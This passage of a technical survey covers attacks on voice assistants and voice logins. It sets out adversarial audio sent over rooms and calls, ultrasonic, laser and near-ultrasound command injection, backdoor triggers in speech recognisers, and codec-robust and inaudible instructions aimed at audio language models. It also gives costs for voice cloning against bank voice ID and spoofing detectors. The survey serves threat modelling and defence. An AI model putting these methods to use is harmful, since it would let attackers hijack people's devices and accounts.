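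Attackers can also disguise a command as broken-up speech. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the features that a speech synthesiser turns into audio, so that people heard stuttering but speech recognisers still transcribed the command. Played aloud, these recordings succeeded 81.3% of the time on commercial services. The researchers assume that the attacker plays them while the owner isn't using the device, so they don't need to be disguised as songs.

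Causing errors is easier than planting a command, because distortion from the room can help the attacker. Liao and colleagues played 100 altered sentences to smartphones indoors and measured a word error rate of 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered sentences played the same way, so the room alone didn't cause the errors. AudioShield, the privacy method in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, worked against Google Assistant in 73% of attempts and Siri in 93%, averaged over several distances. At 10 cm, it worked against Google Assistant every time.

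An attacker who can tamper with a recogniser's training can instead teach it to respond to a trigger sound. *GhostWord* (2026) trained two recognisers, Whisper and MMS, to swap certain words when the trigger played. The trigger remained highly effective from 1.5 metres away in a small office. It needs less precision than a perturbation for an ordinary recogniser, because the model has learned to respond to it, but it has no effect on a clean copy of the model.

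Test conditions often favour the attacker more than a home would. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of speaker verification, the microphone was 30 cm from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. The researchers chose the studio to isolate the effects of the equipment, but the results may not hold in a kitchen. Tests with whole spoken instructions cover longer distances, such as the 2 to 5 metres in *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), a study of voice agents.

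### Phone lines and compressed audio

On a call, the attacker's target may be a system on the line, such as a bank's telephone agent or a meeting's transcription software. It may also be a smart speaker next to the person at the other end, in which case the attack must still work after the sound has passed through both the call and the room.

A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Speech remains easy to understand, but the line removes any part of a perturbation outside this range. An attacker can keep the perturbation within the range, though this leaves fewer frequencies in which to hide it. The Kenansville attack worked over telephone networks, but it can only garble a transcript, not make the system transcribe a sentence the attacker chose.

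Internet calls and voice messages usually go through a lossy codec, which weakens many perturbations. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) reports this effect for an attack meant to disrupt speech language models.

Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, got around this by changing the sound in a form that codecs tend to preserve. Their method, CodecAttack, uses the encoder E and decoder D of EnCodec, a neural codec. It looks for a small change δ to the encoded sound that minimises

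ℓ(f(C_b(D(E(x) + δ))), t),

where f is the audio language model and C_b is compression with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at a bitrate b that varies randomly during the search. This works like the simulated rooms, with bitrates in place of echoes.

CodecAttack made the models produce the attacker's text 85.5% of the time on average at moderate Opus bitrates. An attack that changed the waveform directly never exceeded 26%, even though it trained on the same random bitrates. Without random bitrates in training, CodecAttack's success rate fell to zero at low bitrates. CodecAttack also worked on MP3 and AAC, which it had not trained on.

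About 88% of CodecAttack's energy lay below 4 kHz, so much of it might pass through a phone line. But Roh and colleagues tested the attack through Opus, MP3 and AAC compression, without a loudspeaker or room, and the attacker needs the target model's weights. The result is a good reason not to rely on compression as a defence, but it is weak evidence that an outsider could attack a bank's AI system over the phone.

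### Internet calls

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) published the most detailed study of calls, *When Evil Calls*. They first measured how Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet change sound. All five weakened low and high frequencies, and Skype and Teams also cut a band in the middle, probably because their noise suppression treated the test tone as noise. Losing up to 4% of the data packets made little difference, since the software can send extra data to repair such gaps. Quality fell sharply with heavier losses or a slow connection. Even on a fast connection, the same clip arrived slightly different each time.

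The researchers then sent older attacks through Zoom to a speech recognition service. CommanderSong, Devil's Whisper and four others failed in all ten attempts, and an attack with mangled commands succeeded once. Zoom may not be the only reason for the failures, because some of the attacks were designed for other recognisers. Occam still succeeded every time, but its perturbation had to be about twice as large, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 15.3 dB without Zoom to 9.4 dB.

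TAINT, the new attack by Liu, Yu and colleagues, makes the call part of the search. It minimises

‖δ‖, provided that f(H(x + δ)) = t,

where H stands for everything the call does to the sound. The attacker doesn't need to know H. It is enough to run a call between two computers, send each candidate through it to the recogniser and read the transcript. TAINT estimates from the transcripts which changes would make the perturbation quieter, and combines estimates from successive rounds to reduce the effect of random noise. It also keeps δ within the frequencies that calls preserve.

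With at most 1,500 queries per recording, TAINT produced all ten commands on the services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM over all five calling apps. Like Occam, it starts from a command that already works, so the quality of the disguise is a more useful measure than the perfect score. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 16.7 dB on Google's service and 10.5 dB on IBM's. When the researchers slowed the connection and dropped 6% of the packets, only half the recordings still worked on Microsoft's service. An attacker who expects a poor connection can prepare recordings with a neural network that imitates one.

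To reach a device in the victim's room, the sound also has to come out of the victim's computer. Headphones prevent this. Without them, the result depends on distance, as tests on Google Assistant over Zoom showed. The figures combine two rooms and two loudspeakers:

| Distance from the victim's loudspeaker | Worked on first play | Worked within three plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
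| 1 m | 23 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| 1.5 m | 18 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

Other voices interfere much more. When someone else was speaking in the meeting and the attacker stayed quiet enough that Zoom didn't highlight them as the speaker, only one of ten recordings worked on the first play. All ten worked within ten plays, probably because each play overlapped with different words. When the attacker prepared for a predictable greeting, three in ten worked on the first play and nine in ten within three plays.

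In a listening test with 95 people, the share who heard someone talking in the background ranged from 6% for the Teams recording to 48% for the Skype recording. Almost nobody could make out the words, though most listeners weren't native English speakers. In a real meeting, a siren that repeats ten times would attract attention even if nobody heard a command in it.

### Published attacks on commercial assistants

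In December 2023, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, tested whether published attacks still worked on products. They sent recordings as files to the speech services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft and played recordings to Google Home, Amazon Echo, Siri, Samsung's Bixby and Microsoft's Cortana. For attacks on speech recognition, the totals were:

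| Attack | As a file, three services | Through the air, five assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands rebuilt from their speech features | 28 of 30 | 4 of 50 |
| Commands with short stretches reversed | 27 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Commands with random phase changes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Perturbation made for DeepSpeech | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Devil's Whisper | 22 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| SpecPatch, a short sound that changes the transcript | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
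| SMACK, altered prosody | 9 of 30 | 8 of 50 |

The attacks failed for different reasons. The DeepSpeech perturbation and SpecPatch relied on another model's weights and didn't transfer even when supplied as audio files. Devil's Whisper worked on Google's and Microsoft's services but stopped working when played through the air. To check whether the music was drowning out the command, the researchers played an ordinary spoken command in the same music at the same power, and the assistants recognised it every time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the devices' preprocessing removes the perturbation.

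SMACK did better because its audio is clear speech without added noise, but the false command has to sound similar to the original sentence. Bixby sometimes corrected recognition errors using context, for example changing "an iPhone is coming" to "typhoon is coming" because that made more sense.

Attacks on speaker verification face another obstacle, because a perturbation loud enough to survive playback in a room may stop the assistant from waking up at all. FakeBob's perturbations had to be about as loud as the speech to survive playback, and none of them fooled Google's assistant, Siri or Bixby. When the owner's real wake phrase was played only 5 dB louder than white noise, Siri responded 20% of the time and Bixby never did. This sensitivity to noise may also make it hard for the owner to wake the device in a noisy room.

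Imitation wake words worked far more often. The three best imitations for each of four assistants woke the assistant in 70% to 100% of attempts, but they sounded so close to the real phrases that people might also confuse the two.

The failures don't show that the underlying weaknesses are gone. The mangled commands used fixed amounts of distortion, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had adjusted the distortion to each target. Ten attempts per device is also a small sample, since an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time. The survey didn't test TAINT, which had worked on Google Assistant and Echo a year earlier. ZQ-Attack succeeded on Siri a year after the survey. For a new device, the useful test is whether an attack designed for playback works at a realistic distance while people are talking.

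### The profile

| Question | Attacker near the device | Attacker on a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | A chosen command or a wrong transcript | A chosen command, or a false or useless transcript |
| Who is the attacker? | A visitor, someone who can leave a loudspeaker nearby, or someone whose audio the household plays | A caller or meeting participant |
| Where does the sound enter? | The air, often from 10 cm to 3 m in tests of hidden commands | The call itself, or the air beside the victim's loudspeaker |
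| What does the attacker know? | The model's weights, similar public models or the results of queries; a range of plausible rooms | The same, plus the calling app or codec and roughly how good the connection is |
| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited rehearsals on a similar device; live attempts until someone becomes suspicious | Rehearsals over private calls; live attempts until someone hangs up or removes the attacker |
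| Who must not notice? | Anyone within earshot | The other participants, anyone near the victim's loudspeaker and the operator of a telephone agent |
| What does it cost? | A loudspeaker and from ten minutes to half a day of computing per recording | For TAINT, about an hour and $1.50 per recording at the price assumed earlier |

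## Attacks through the physics of the microphone

The attacks in the previous section all put audible sound into the room, even when nobody could make out a command in it. An attacker can also send ultrasound or light, which the microphone turns into an ordinary spoken command. The recogniser then receives real speech, so the attacker doesn't need its weights, a surrogate model or thousands of queries.

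### How ultrasound becomes speech

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the air pressure. Zhang and colleagues model the slight distortion in real microphones and amplifiers by adding a squared term:

s_out = A·s + B·s²,

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. The squared term hardly matters for normal speech, but it grows quickly as the sound gets louder.

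Suppose the attacker uses a recorded command, m(t), to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier. AM radio works the same way. The sound in the air is

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft).

All its frequencies lie close to f, so people hear nothing. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, the squared term is

B·s² = (B/2) · (1 + m(t))² · (1 + cos(4πft)).

The part multiplied by cos(4πft) lies around twice the carrier frequency. The low-pass filter removes it, along with A·s, and leaves

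B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)².

B/2 is a constant voltage, which carries no sound. B·m(t) is the command at its original, audible frequencies, and the last term is distortion.

Take a 1 kHz tone as the command and a 30 kHz carrier, so that m(t) = a · cos(2π · 1000t). The sound in the air then consists of three ultrasonic tones, and squaring produces the sums and differences of their frequencies:

| Stage | Frequencies |
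| --- | --- |
| In the air | 29, 30 and 31 kHz |
| Added by the squared term | 0, 1 and 2 kHz; 58 to 62 kHz |
| After the low-pass filter | 1 and 2 kHz, plus the constant |

The 2 kHz tone is the distortion, and its amplitude is a/4 times that of the 1 kHz tone, or 25% when a = 1. Halving a halves this percentage but also halves the strength of the recovered command. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with a 2 kHz tone, which reappeared in the output of both types of microphone they tried.

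Squaring also limits the attack's range. When the distance doubles, the amplitude of a sound roughly halves, so ordinary speech loses 6 dB. The recovered command's amplitude drops to a quarter, a loss of 12 dB, and the air also absorbs some of the ultrasound. More power helps only up to a point. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacker's loudspeaker distorts too, and at high power it starts to play the command audibly. Roy and colleagues (2018) reached about 7.6 metres by splitting the signal among 61 loudspeakers, which would be hard to hide in someone's home.

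### Ultrasound through the air

DolphinAttack (Zhang and colleagues, 2017) worked on nearly all of 16 device models running seven recognisers. Its maximum range varied by device from 2 cm to 175 cm, and was 165 cm for an Amazon Echo. Most tests used laboratory equipment, but a portable version made from a smartphone and less than $3 worth of extra parts worked from up to 27 cm away. An attacker could get that close by walking past a desk or standing next to the victim in a queue.

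Background noise weakened the attack. At 20 cm, the command "turn on airplane mode" always worked on an Apple Watch with office noise playing, but only 30% of the time with street noise. Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), which developed the same idea in parallel, reports somewhat longer ranges. Their attack always worked on an Android phone at 3 metres and worked 80% of the time on an Echo at 2 metres.

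### Ultrasound through a tabletop

Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a small vibrating disc to the underside of a table and sent the modulated ultrasound through the tabletop into a phone lying on it. The attack succeeded on 15 of 17 phone models, whichever way they faced. Blocking a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape stopped DolphinAttack but not SurfingAttack.

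The disc cost $5, although the researchers drove it with a laboratory signal generator and, for longer distances, an amplifier. They attacked a phone 9 metres away through an aluminium strip only 15 cm wide. Vibrations spread out sideways in an ordinary tabletop, so the range there would probably be shorter. Through fibreboard, a common material for cheap desks, the attack reached about 50 cm, and it failed on a plastic table.

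A microphone hidden under the table let the researchers hear the phone's replies, which made two-way attacks possible. They got a phone to turn down its volume and read out a text message containing a login code, which the microphone picked up. They also made it call a contact and talked to that person in a synthetic version of the owner's voice. Five volunteers noticed nothing as long as they didn't look at their screens.

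Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the command. Yan and colleagues reduced this by choosing a type of vibration that smears less. *SUAD* (2025) instead corrects the command in advance for the table's material and thickness and the distance to the phone.

### Loudspeakers the victim already owns

Ordinary loudspeakers can't play most ultrasound, but many can produce tones between 16 and 22 kHz, which most adults hear poorly or not at all. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) used this range to attack a device through a loudspeaker in the victim's home. The attacker puts the signal into an app, a web page or a video and needs no special equipment.

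The range is only 6 kHz wide, but amplitude modulation produces two mirror-image copies of the command, one on each side of the carrier, which together would take up 12 kHz. Xia and colleagues therefore kept only one copy. In the earlier example, this would leave tones at 30 and 31 kHz, which still differ by 1 kHz.

The attack worked on 16 of the 17 devices tested, all but the iPhone 6 Plus, when the sound came from a different device. It worked on ten when the sound came from the device's own loudspeaker. A voice assistant mutes its loudspeaker or turns it down after the wake word, which left as little as 0.77 seconds for the command. "Open the door" fits in that time if the synthetic voice speaks quickly.

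The range depended on both the loudspeaker and the target device. For all but one target, an iPhone XR's loudspeaker had to be within 10 cm. A Samsung television could attack an Echo Dot from 3.5 metres but an iPhone XR from only 35 cm. Xia and colleagues think the iPhone tolerates less distortion because it checks who says the wake word.

The loudspeaker also had to be at 70% to 80% of full volume. Music or speech in the same recording could drown out the signal, so the researchers placed it in silent passages. MP3 compression stopped the attack on Siri but not on the other assistants. Some young people can hear the attack's frequencies.

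*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) showed that near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers can also deliver inaudible instructions to language models that take spoken input.

### Light and radio waves

Sugawara and colleagues found that small microphones respond to light as well as sound. If a laser's brightness varies with the command as

I(t) = I₀ + I₁ · m(t),

the microphone's output follows m(t). Light needs no ultrasonic carrier, and the command doesn't depend on a squared term. When the researchers opened a microphone and shone a laser on its chip, they got a strong signal, which disappeared after they covered the chip with opaque epoxy. The membrane still responded to light, so there are at least two effects. Light probably produces a current in the chip and makes the membrane vibrate.

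All 17 devices tested were vulnerable, including smart speakers, phones, tablets and a thermostat. A distance counted as successful only if the device recognised four commands correctly three times in a row. With a laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer, a Google Home and an Echo Plus responded to commands at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. The phones and tablets needed a laser 12 times as strong and stopped responding beyond 5 to 20 metres.

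In a more realistic test, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a windowsill 75 metres away, and the command got through a closed double-glazed window. The cheapest setup cost about $350 plus a laptop, and it needed a telephoto lens to reach 110 metres.

Electromagnetic injection uses radio waves to create a voltage in the wiring, bypassing the microphone's membrane. Kasmi and Esteves demonstrated it on smartphones in 2015, using the headphone cable as an antenna. Xia and colleagues list a range of 1.2 metres for this attack. It needs special equipment but no line of sight. A later version by Kasmi and Esteves sent the signal along a cable, so its range was the cable's length.

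### Knowing the microphone instead of the model

The attacker has to find out which signals a particular microphone turns into clear speech. DolphinAttack worked on an iPhone 4s from 175 cm but on an iPhone 6s from only 4 cm, although both ran Siri. Two iPhones of the same model gave similar results, so tests on the same model as the victim's should carry over. Light Commands only required knowing where the microphone openings were, and the signal didn't have to be adjusted for each device.

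One method can therefore work against many recognisers. Retraining or replacing the recogniser doesn't remove the weakness, because the command reaches it as speech it is supposed to understand.

The range and power an attack needs still depend partly on the recogniser. On one iPhone, DolphinAttack reached Siri from 30 cm but Google Chrome's voice search from only 16 cm. Facebook's Portal speaker ran two assistants on the same microphone, and controlling Facebook's own assistant took six times as much laser power as controlling Alexa.

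If a phone checks who says the wake word, the attacker also needs a voice that passes the check. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and found that 35 of 89 others could also activate it. In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues found a match among 18 stock voices for each of four phones and tablets trained on a real woman's voice. As in the 2017 study, the devices checked only the wake word, so a man's voice could speak the rest of the command.

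### What gets in the attacker's way

Light attacks need a clear line of sight to the microphone and careful aiming, so a phone in someone's hand is a much harder target than a speaker on a windowsill. A modified laser torch removed the need for careful aiming by lighting up a whole Google Home, but only from about 10 metres. Ultrasound sent through the air also works best with a clear path. Sending it through a tabletop removes this requirement but limits the attacker to devices lying on the table. SurfingAttack, which uses this method, couldn't reach the microphones of an Amazon Echo or Google Home.

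Individual devices also vary in ways that the attacker can't change. The two phones that resisted SurfingAttack both had curved backs. Yan and colleagues installed the same operating system on one of them and on a vulnerable phone, and the results stayed the same. They concluded that the phone's body was probably responsible for the difference.

Even when the command is silent, the owner may hear the reply or see the device light up. To hide the reply, the attacker can first tell the device to lower its volume. In a quiet laboratory, a phone's replies at its three lowest volume settings faded into the background noise beyond about 50 cm. An attack played through the device's own loudspeaker is harder to hide. Of the assistants Xia and colleagues tested, only Siri on iPhones had a separate volume setting for its replies. On the others, turning down the reply also turned down the attack.

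Some commands require a PIN, which helps only if the system limits the number of guesses. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts, but a popular smart lock that Sugawara and colleagues controlled through Google Assistant had no limit. At 13 seconds per guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 36 hours. Phone owners can also disable the assistant on the lock screen, which stops all these attacks while the phone is locked.

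### Hardware remedies

Protection has to come before the low-pass filter that follows the amplifier, for example from a microphone that responds less to ultrasound. A better filter wouldn't help, because the command is already at audible frequencies when it gets there. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a circuit that would detect modulated ultrasound before the filter, work out the hidden command and subtract it, but such circuits can't protect devices that people already own.

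One possible defense is an amplifier with low gain, which boosts the signal less, but the iPhone 6 Plus shows that this can also make a phone less responsive to quiet speech. DolphinAttack could activate the phone from only 2 cm away, which Xia and colleagues traced to its low-gain amplifier. At 18 kHz, its output stayed proportional to the input up to 115 dB, compared with 73 dB for the iPhone X, a difference of more than 100 times in sound pressure. But when the researchers played "Hey Siri" softly from 50 cm, the iPhone 6 Plus responded 10% of the time, while the iPhone X and XR always did.

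A device can also look for traces of demodulation, the process that turns the ultrasound into speech. Software can square the high-frequency part of a recording and check whether the result resembles the speech. An attacker can't easily avoid this resemblance, because the attack depends on it. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, the check separated 200 attack recordings from 100 genuine ones without error, but the test was small and used recordings from a single phone model.

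This check has to run on the device. Speech services often receive audio at 16,000 samples a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, so the evidence is lost before the command reaches them. A similar check by Yan and colleagues doesn't work on phones whose filters remove everything above 10 kHz, and a laser attack leaves no ultrasonic trace to detect.

A device with several microphones can detect both ultrasonic and laser attacks. EarArray, a defence that Li and colleagues describe, uses the fact that ultrasound fades faster than audible sound, so its strength differs more between microphones. A device could detect a narrow laser beam because it reaches only one microphone, whereas a voice reaches them all. All 17 devices in the Light Commands tests had more than one microphone, but none rejected a command that reached only one. An attacker could get around such a check with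 a beam wide enough to reach every microphone.

Physical barriers are a simpler defense. An opaque shield inside the microphone can block a straight beam of light while sound travels around it. The thin fabric on a Google Home Mini didn't block the beam, but Sugawara and colleagues expected thicker fabric to. Moving a smart speaker away from the window removes the line of sight from outside. A two-layer tablecloth with a non-woven backing reduced SurfingAttack's success rate to zero, but a phone case made little difference.

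There is little public evidence on devices sold today. The detailed tests cover products from 2021 and earlier, so the attack ranges they report may no longer apply, and manufacturers may have since added shields or comparisons between microphones. The results from 2026 rule out a universal fix for near-ultrasound attacks. A threat model should assume that a device's microphone is vulnerable until the manufacturer provides test results for that product.

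### The profile

| Question | Ultrasound through air | Ultrasound through a tabletop | Near-ultrasound from the victim's loudspeaker | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the attacker want? | A command carried out | A command carried out, or private information read aloud | A command carried out, often a very short one | A command carried out, such as opening a door |
| Who is the attacker? | Someone nearby, or someone who can leave a device there | Someone who can hide a device under the table | Anyone whose app, web page or video the victim plays | Someone with a view of the device, perhaps from another building |
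| Where does the sound enter? | The microphone's circuitry, from up to about 3 m with one loudspeaker | The microphone's circuitry, through the phone's body | The microphone's circuitry, from a few centimetres to 4.6 m | The microphone's chip and membrane, from up to 110 m or more |
| What does the attacker know? | The device model and a voice that passes any wake-word check | The same, plus the table's material and thickness | The same as for air, plus how the assistant controls its volume | The same as for air, plus where the microphone openings are |
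| How many attempts are possible? | Unlimited rehearsals on the same model; live attempts until someone notices | The same, for as long as the device stays hidden | The same, each time the victim plays the sound | The same, while the view stays clear |
| Who must not notice? | Anyone who could hear the reply or see the device respond | The same, plus anyone who looks under the table | The same as for air, plus young people who can hear the signal | The same as for air, plus anyone who could see the beam's spot |
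| What does it cost? | A phone and under $3 of parts at close range; laboratory equipment for more | $5 for the disc, plus a signal generator and amplifier | No special equipment | About $350 and a laptop, plus a telephoto lens for long range |

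## What a cloned voice lets an attacker do

Some of the attacks on microphones needed a voice that a phone would accept as its owner's, and researchers found one by trying stock synthetic voices until one matched. With voice cloning, an attacker can instead copy the owner's voice from a recording. Fraudsters use cloned voices to deceive people. Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions* describes a case in which the calls went on for two weeks. An attacker can also use a clone to pass a voice login, or use cloned speech as training data, either to build a private imitation of the login system or to plant a backdoor in a speech recogniser.

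### From a recording to a new sentence

A cloning system has two main parts. An encoder condenses a recording of the person into a speaker representation, a list of numbers much like the embedding that a voice login stores at enrolment. A speech generator then produces audio that combines this voice with the words the attacker wants. In text-to-speech, the words come from typed text:

y = G(w, e(r)),

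where r is the recording of the victim, e(r) the speaker representation, w the text and y the new speech. In voice conversion, the words come from a recording x of somebody else:

y = G(c(x), e(r)),

where c(x) captures what that person said but not whose voice it was. Text-to-speech is enough for a fixed phrase. Voice conversion keeps the attacker's own timing and intonation, which helps in a conversation.

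A generator trained on thousands of speakers can often imitate a new voice from its speaker representation alone. This is called zero-shot cloning. The attacker can also fine-tune the generator on recordings of the victim, which takes more audio and time but usually gives a closer copy.

Voice converters rarely have recordings of two people saying the same sentences with the same timing, so they need another way to learn. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe one that converts speech from person A to person B and back again, and penalises

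‖G_B→A(G_A→B(x)) − x‖,

the difference between the result and the original. This keeps the words intact. Meanwhile, a second network learns to tell converted speech from real recordings of B, and the converter learns to fool it. Training therefore already includes a contest with a simple detector of fake speech.

A voice-cloning model is built to reproduce the characteristics that a speaker verification system compares, so a good clone scores high for the same reason the real customer does.

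### What a clone costs

According to Kamel and colleagues, cloning a voice once took hours of recordings, but some systems now need only seconds. They also describe Foice, a 2024 attack that estimated a person's voice from a photograph of their face and often got past voice checks by WeChat and Microsoft Azure.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, list what six systems need for each new speaker:

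| System | Type | Open source | Speech needed | Time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | Yes | 0.5 to 2 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | Yes | 1 to 5 minutes | About 2 hours |
| RVC | Voice conversion | Yes | 10 to 30 minutes | About 2 hours |
| ElevenLabs | Text-to-speech | No | 2 to 30 minutes | About $0.73 |
| Doubao | Text-to-speech | No | 0.5 to 2 minutes | About $15 |
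| Aliyun | Text-to-speech | No | 20 to 30 minutes | About $645 |

Two hours of training would cost $4 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting a graphics card, so money is not much of an obstacle. For many victims, the audio is also easy to get. A podcast can supply half an hour of speech, and a phone call half a minute. Someone who never speaks in public is harder to clone, so a threat model should cover whose voices the system accepts and how easily an outsider could record them.

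In 2023, Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* reported that online trolls had used ElevenLabs to copy people's voices without consent. A company that hosts a cloning service can require proof of consent, for instance by having the speaker read a new sentence aloud, and can close the accounts of customers who abuse the service. Neither safeguard stops someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

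### Passing a voice login

Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with the three open systems in the table and tested the clones against a speaker verification model. They had set the model's threshold so that it accepted a stranger only once in 10,000 attempts.

| System | Cloned speech accepted | Average similarity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
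| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The average Bert-VITS2 clone also scores in this range, so a threshold high enough to stop most of those clones would also reject many genuine customers.

If each attempt had an independent 43.1% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts would get in 94% of the time (1 − 0.569⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, because some voices may clone badly every time. But an attacker can make as many versions as they like and pick the best, for example by scoring them with their own speaker model.

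The experiment is weaker evidence about banks than its abstract suggests. Hong and colleagues tested the clones on ECAPA-TDNN, a research model they had trained on public data, not on the commercial speaker verification systems that the abstract says clones easily bypass. They made the clones from 20 minutes of speech per person, though they describe the samples as very small. That is ten times the most that GPT-SoVITS needs according to their own table, so the bypass rates don't apply to a clone made from a 30-second clip. They also didn't test the clones over a phone line.

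### Detecting synthetic speech

A voice login can add an anti-spoofing detector and accept a caller only if

s_speaker > τ₁ and s_live > τ₂,

where s_speaker measures how closely the voice matches the customer's, s_live how much the sound resembles live human speech, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds.

Hong and colleagues trained such a detector on speech from their three cloning systems. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems, but 24.84% on speech from eight other synthesisers. The second test had only 326 recordings. At the equal-error threshold, the detector misclassified about 39 of the 157 real recordings and 42 of the 169 synthetic ones.

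They conclude that the detector had memorised traces of particular synthesisers. It handled a change of language much better, with error rates of 3.48% and 4.59% on two older English collections. But recording conditions may explain part of the rise. Background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and the new recordings came mainly from closed products and demonstrations. Training with added noise brought the error rate in noise down to 2.55%, which suggests that noise is the easier problem to fix, since an operator can imitate noise in advance but can't collect samples from a synthesiser that doesn't exist yet.

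ASVspoof 5 is the best-known public test of how well detectors catch fakes from unseen synthesisers. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers collected real speech from volunteers and had contributors tune their fakes against surrogate detectors. For the first time in the series, some fakes also contained adversarial perturbations. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), contestants could train on fakes from eight text-to-speech systems and were then tested on 16 attacks that weren't in the training data. The organisers' baseline detector had an equal error rate of 29.12%. The best entry, which was allowed outside training data, had a rate of 2.59%.

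Commercial detectors have since done much better on the same collection. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an equal error rate of 0.14% for their company's detector, ARCAS 290M, and list rates of 0.38% to 0.79% for four competitors. It made 521 mistakes on 680,774 recordings, and phone codecs hardly affected it. But the attacks in ASVspoof 5 are more than two years old, so developers have had time to study them. The score is good evidence that the detector can handle familiar synthesisers and phone codecs, but weaker evidence that it would catch speech from a new synthesiser.

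Detectors can still fail badly on other material. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a test of eleven academic detectors on fakes from social media, where error rates ranged from 40% to 50%, and guessing at random would give 50%. ARCAS 290M's error rate was less than half the lowest of these. Another collection contains real and fake speech played through loudspeakers and re-recorded, and published detectors scored between 38% and 56% on it without extra training. This matters for phone logins because an attacker can hold a loudspeaker to the phone.

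False alarms also limit how strict an operator can make a detector. Kamel and colleagues cite reports that the Bank of Ireland's voice identification handles about 11,000 calls a day. If nearly all the callers are genuine, a detector with ARCAS 290M's false alarm rate of 0.16% would stop about 17 genuine callers a day. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of genuine callers would stop more than 2,700 a day, and the bank would have to make it less strict or switch it off.

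One network can also do both checks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) presents a model that would have come second among the ASVspoof 5 entries that were allowed to use outside training data, although it used none. But its training included all seven codecs from the evaluation, an advantage an operator facing an unknown phone connection wouldn't have.

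### Attacking the detector as well

An attacker who expects a detector can add a perturbation δ to the cloned speech x and minimise

L_speaker(x + δ) + λ · L_detector(x + δ).

The first loss falls as the voice gets closer to the victim's, and the second falls as the detector scores the speech as more likely to be real. The number λ sets their relative weight.

Kamel and colleagues survey attacks on spoofing detectors. In 2019, researchers with a detector's weights raised its error rate to between 85% and 95%. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate detector to imitate the target. A 2025 attack that used this method fooled two well-known research detectors more than 90% of the time. Another 2025 attack, by Kamel and other researchers, changed frequencies that people can't hear and got past combined speaker and spoofing checks 82% of the time. It may work less well over the phone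 because phone calls lose some of those frequencies.

In an attack called Malafide, the attacker computes one fixed filter and reuses it on any synthetic speech. ASVspoof 5 includes Malafide, and ARCAS 290M detected at least 99.9% of the fakes that used it. But nobody designed those filters to beat ARCAS 290M, and Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark like theirs doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

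### Cloned voices at real banks

Journalists have used cloned voices to pass the voice checks on their own bank accounts. In 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice uploaded five minutes of speech to a free ElevenLabs service and, after some adjustments, used the clone to get into a Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. The BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* (November 2024) reports a similar test by Vahl, in which a clone made from a radio interview passed the checks at Santander and Halifax with the phrase "my voice is my password". The clone also worked when Vahl played it from an iPad at a kitchen table.

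Vahl called from the phone number registered with the bank, so a criminal would probably have had to steal the phone and keep it unlocked. That makes the phone a second factor, provided the bank verifies where the call comes from and doesn't rely on the displayed number, which callers can fake. The clone got Vahl only as far as the automated service, but that service can reveal recent transactions, which fraudsters can mention when they ring the customer and pretend to be the bank.

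Both banks replied that voice ID was more secure than asking customers for information they know. That may be true, because fraudsters can look up a mother's maiden name or buy a stolen password, but the banks were comparing voice ID only with other weak methods. Neither test gives a failure rate, so the tests show only that a clone can get through.

### What banks offer now

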